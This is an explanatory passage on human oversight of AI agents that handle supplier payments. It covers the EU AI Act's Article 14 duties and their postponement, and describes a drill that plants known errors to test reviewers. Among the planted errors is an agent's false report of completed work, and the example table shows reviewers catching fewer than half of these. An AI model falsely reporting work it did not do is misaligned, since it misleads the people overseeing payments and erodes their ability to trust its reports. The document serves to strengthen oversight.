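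These views conflict less once the company applies them to different actions. It can let the agents prepare ordinary payments within fixed limits, then check a sample and investigate the few alerts that are likely to be real. People should decide on new bank details, unusually large payments and anything that would cut a supplier off. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found a similar division of effort among 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits beforehand, worked on plans with their agents, watched them and reviewed the results. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, even though code with a silent fault can pass its tests.

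### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which it is used. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the organisation using the system to carry out.

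As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. But when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

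The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

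Paying suppliers isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 probably won't apply to the invoice agents. It would normally apply if the company used an agent to screen job applicants or evaluate its clerks. Article 14's list of abilities is still a useful check for the finance department. Clerks can't interpret the output if they have 0.6 seconds for each action, or interrupt the agents if they can't pause the payment service.

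### Planting errors to test the supervisors

A company can have the right screens, rules and job titles without knowing whether its supervisors catch errors. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that a record of approvals and rejections doesn't show whether reviewers examined the work carefully or approved or rejected it without checking. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing agents in drug development, accordingly treats human review as a control that needs its own validation.

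The most direct test is to plant errors whose correct answers the company already knows:

1. Choose errors that matter, such as a changed account with no recorded phone call, a credit note prepared as a payment, and a report of work that the agent didn't do.
2. Mark each one in the payment service, out of the reviewers' sight, so that no money can leave even if everyone approves it.
3. Mix the errors with ordinary work over several weeks and at different times of day. If they arrive all at once, the reviewers will be unusually alert.
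4. Include difficult but legitimate cases, because a clerk who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
5. Record when each error appeared, when somebody noticed it and when the harmful activity would have stopped.

The staff should know that the company runs such tests, but not when. Suppose that one produces these results:

| Planted error | Number | Caught | Caught within an hour |
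|---|---|---|---|
| Changed account with no phone call | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Credit note prepared as a payment | 20 | 14 | 9 |
| False report of completed work | 20 | 9 | 3 |
| All | 60 | 42 | 30 |

Reviewers caught 70 per cent of errors overall, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 57 to 80 per cent. They caught fewer than half of the false reports, a serious weakness that the overall rate hides. The company should also avoid quoting an average detection time, because it would leave out the 18 errors that nobody caught. The share of errors caught within an hour, 50 per cent, is a fairer measure of speed.

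The company can calculate how many more errors a delay in noticing a fault would allow. If a fault affects one action in 1,000, the agents make six bad payments or changes an hour, so noticing it after four hours instead of one allows another 18. A separate drill, using copies of the agents and a simulated bank, should test stopping the agents, because they can take up to 100 more actions in each minute between the decision to stop them and their last action.

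Before the test, the company should set its pass marks and decide what it will do if reviewers fall short. Telling them to concentrate probably won't be enough. If reviewers catch 19 of 20 errors early in the day but only 10 of 20 after their fiftieth approval, the company should give each reviewer fewer approvals, then plant new errors to check whether they catch more.
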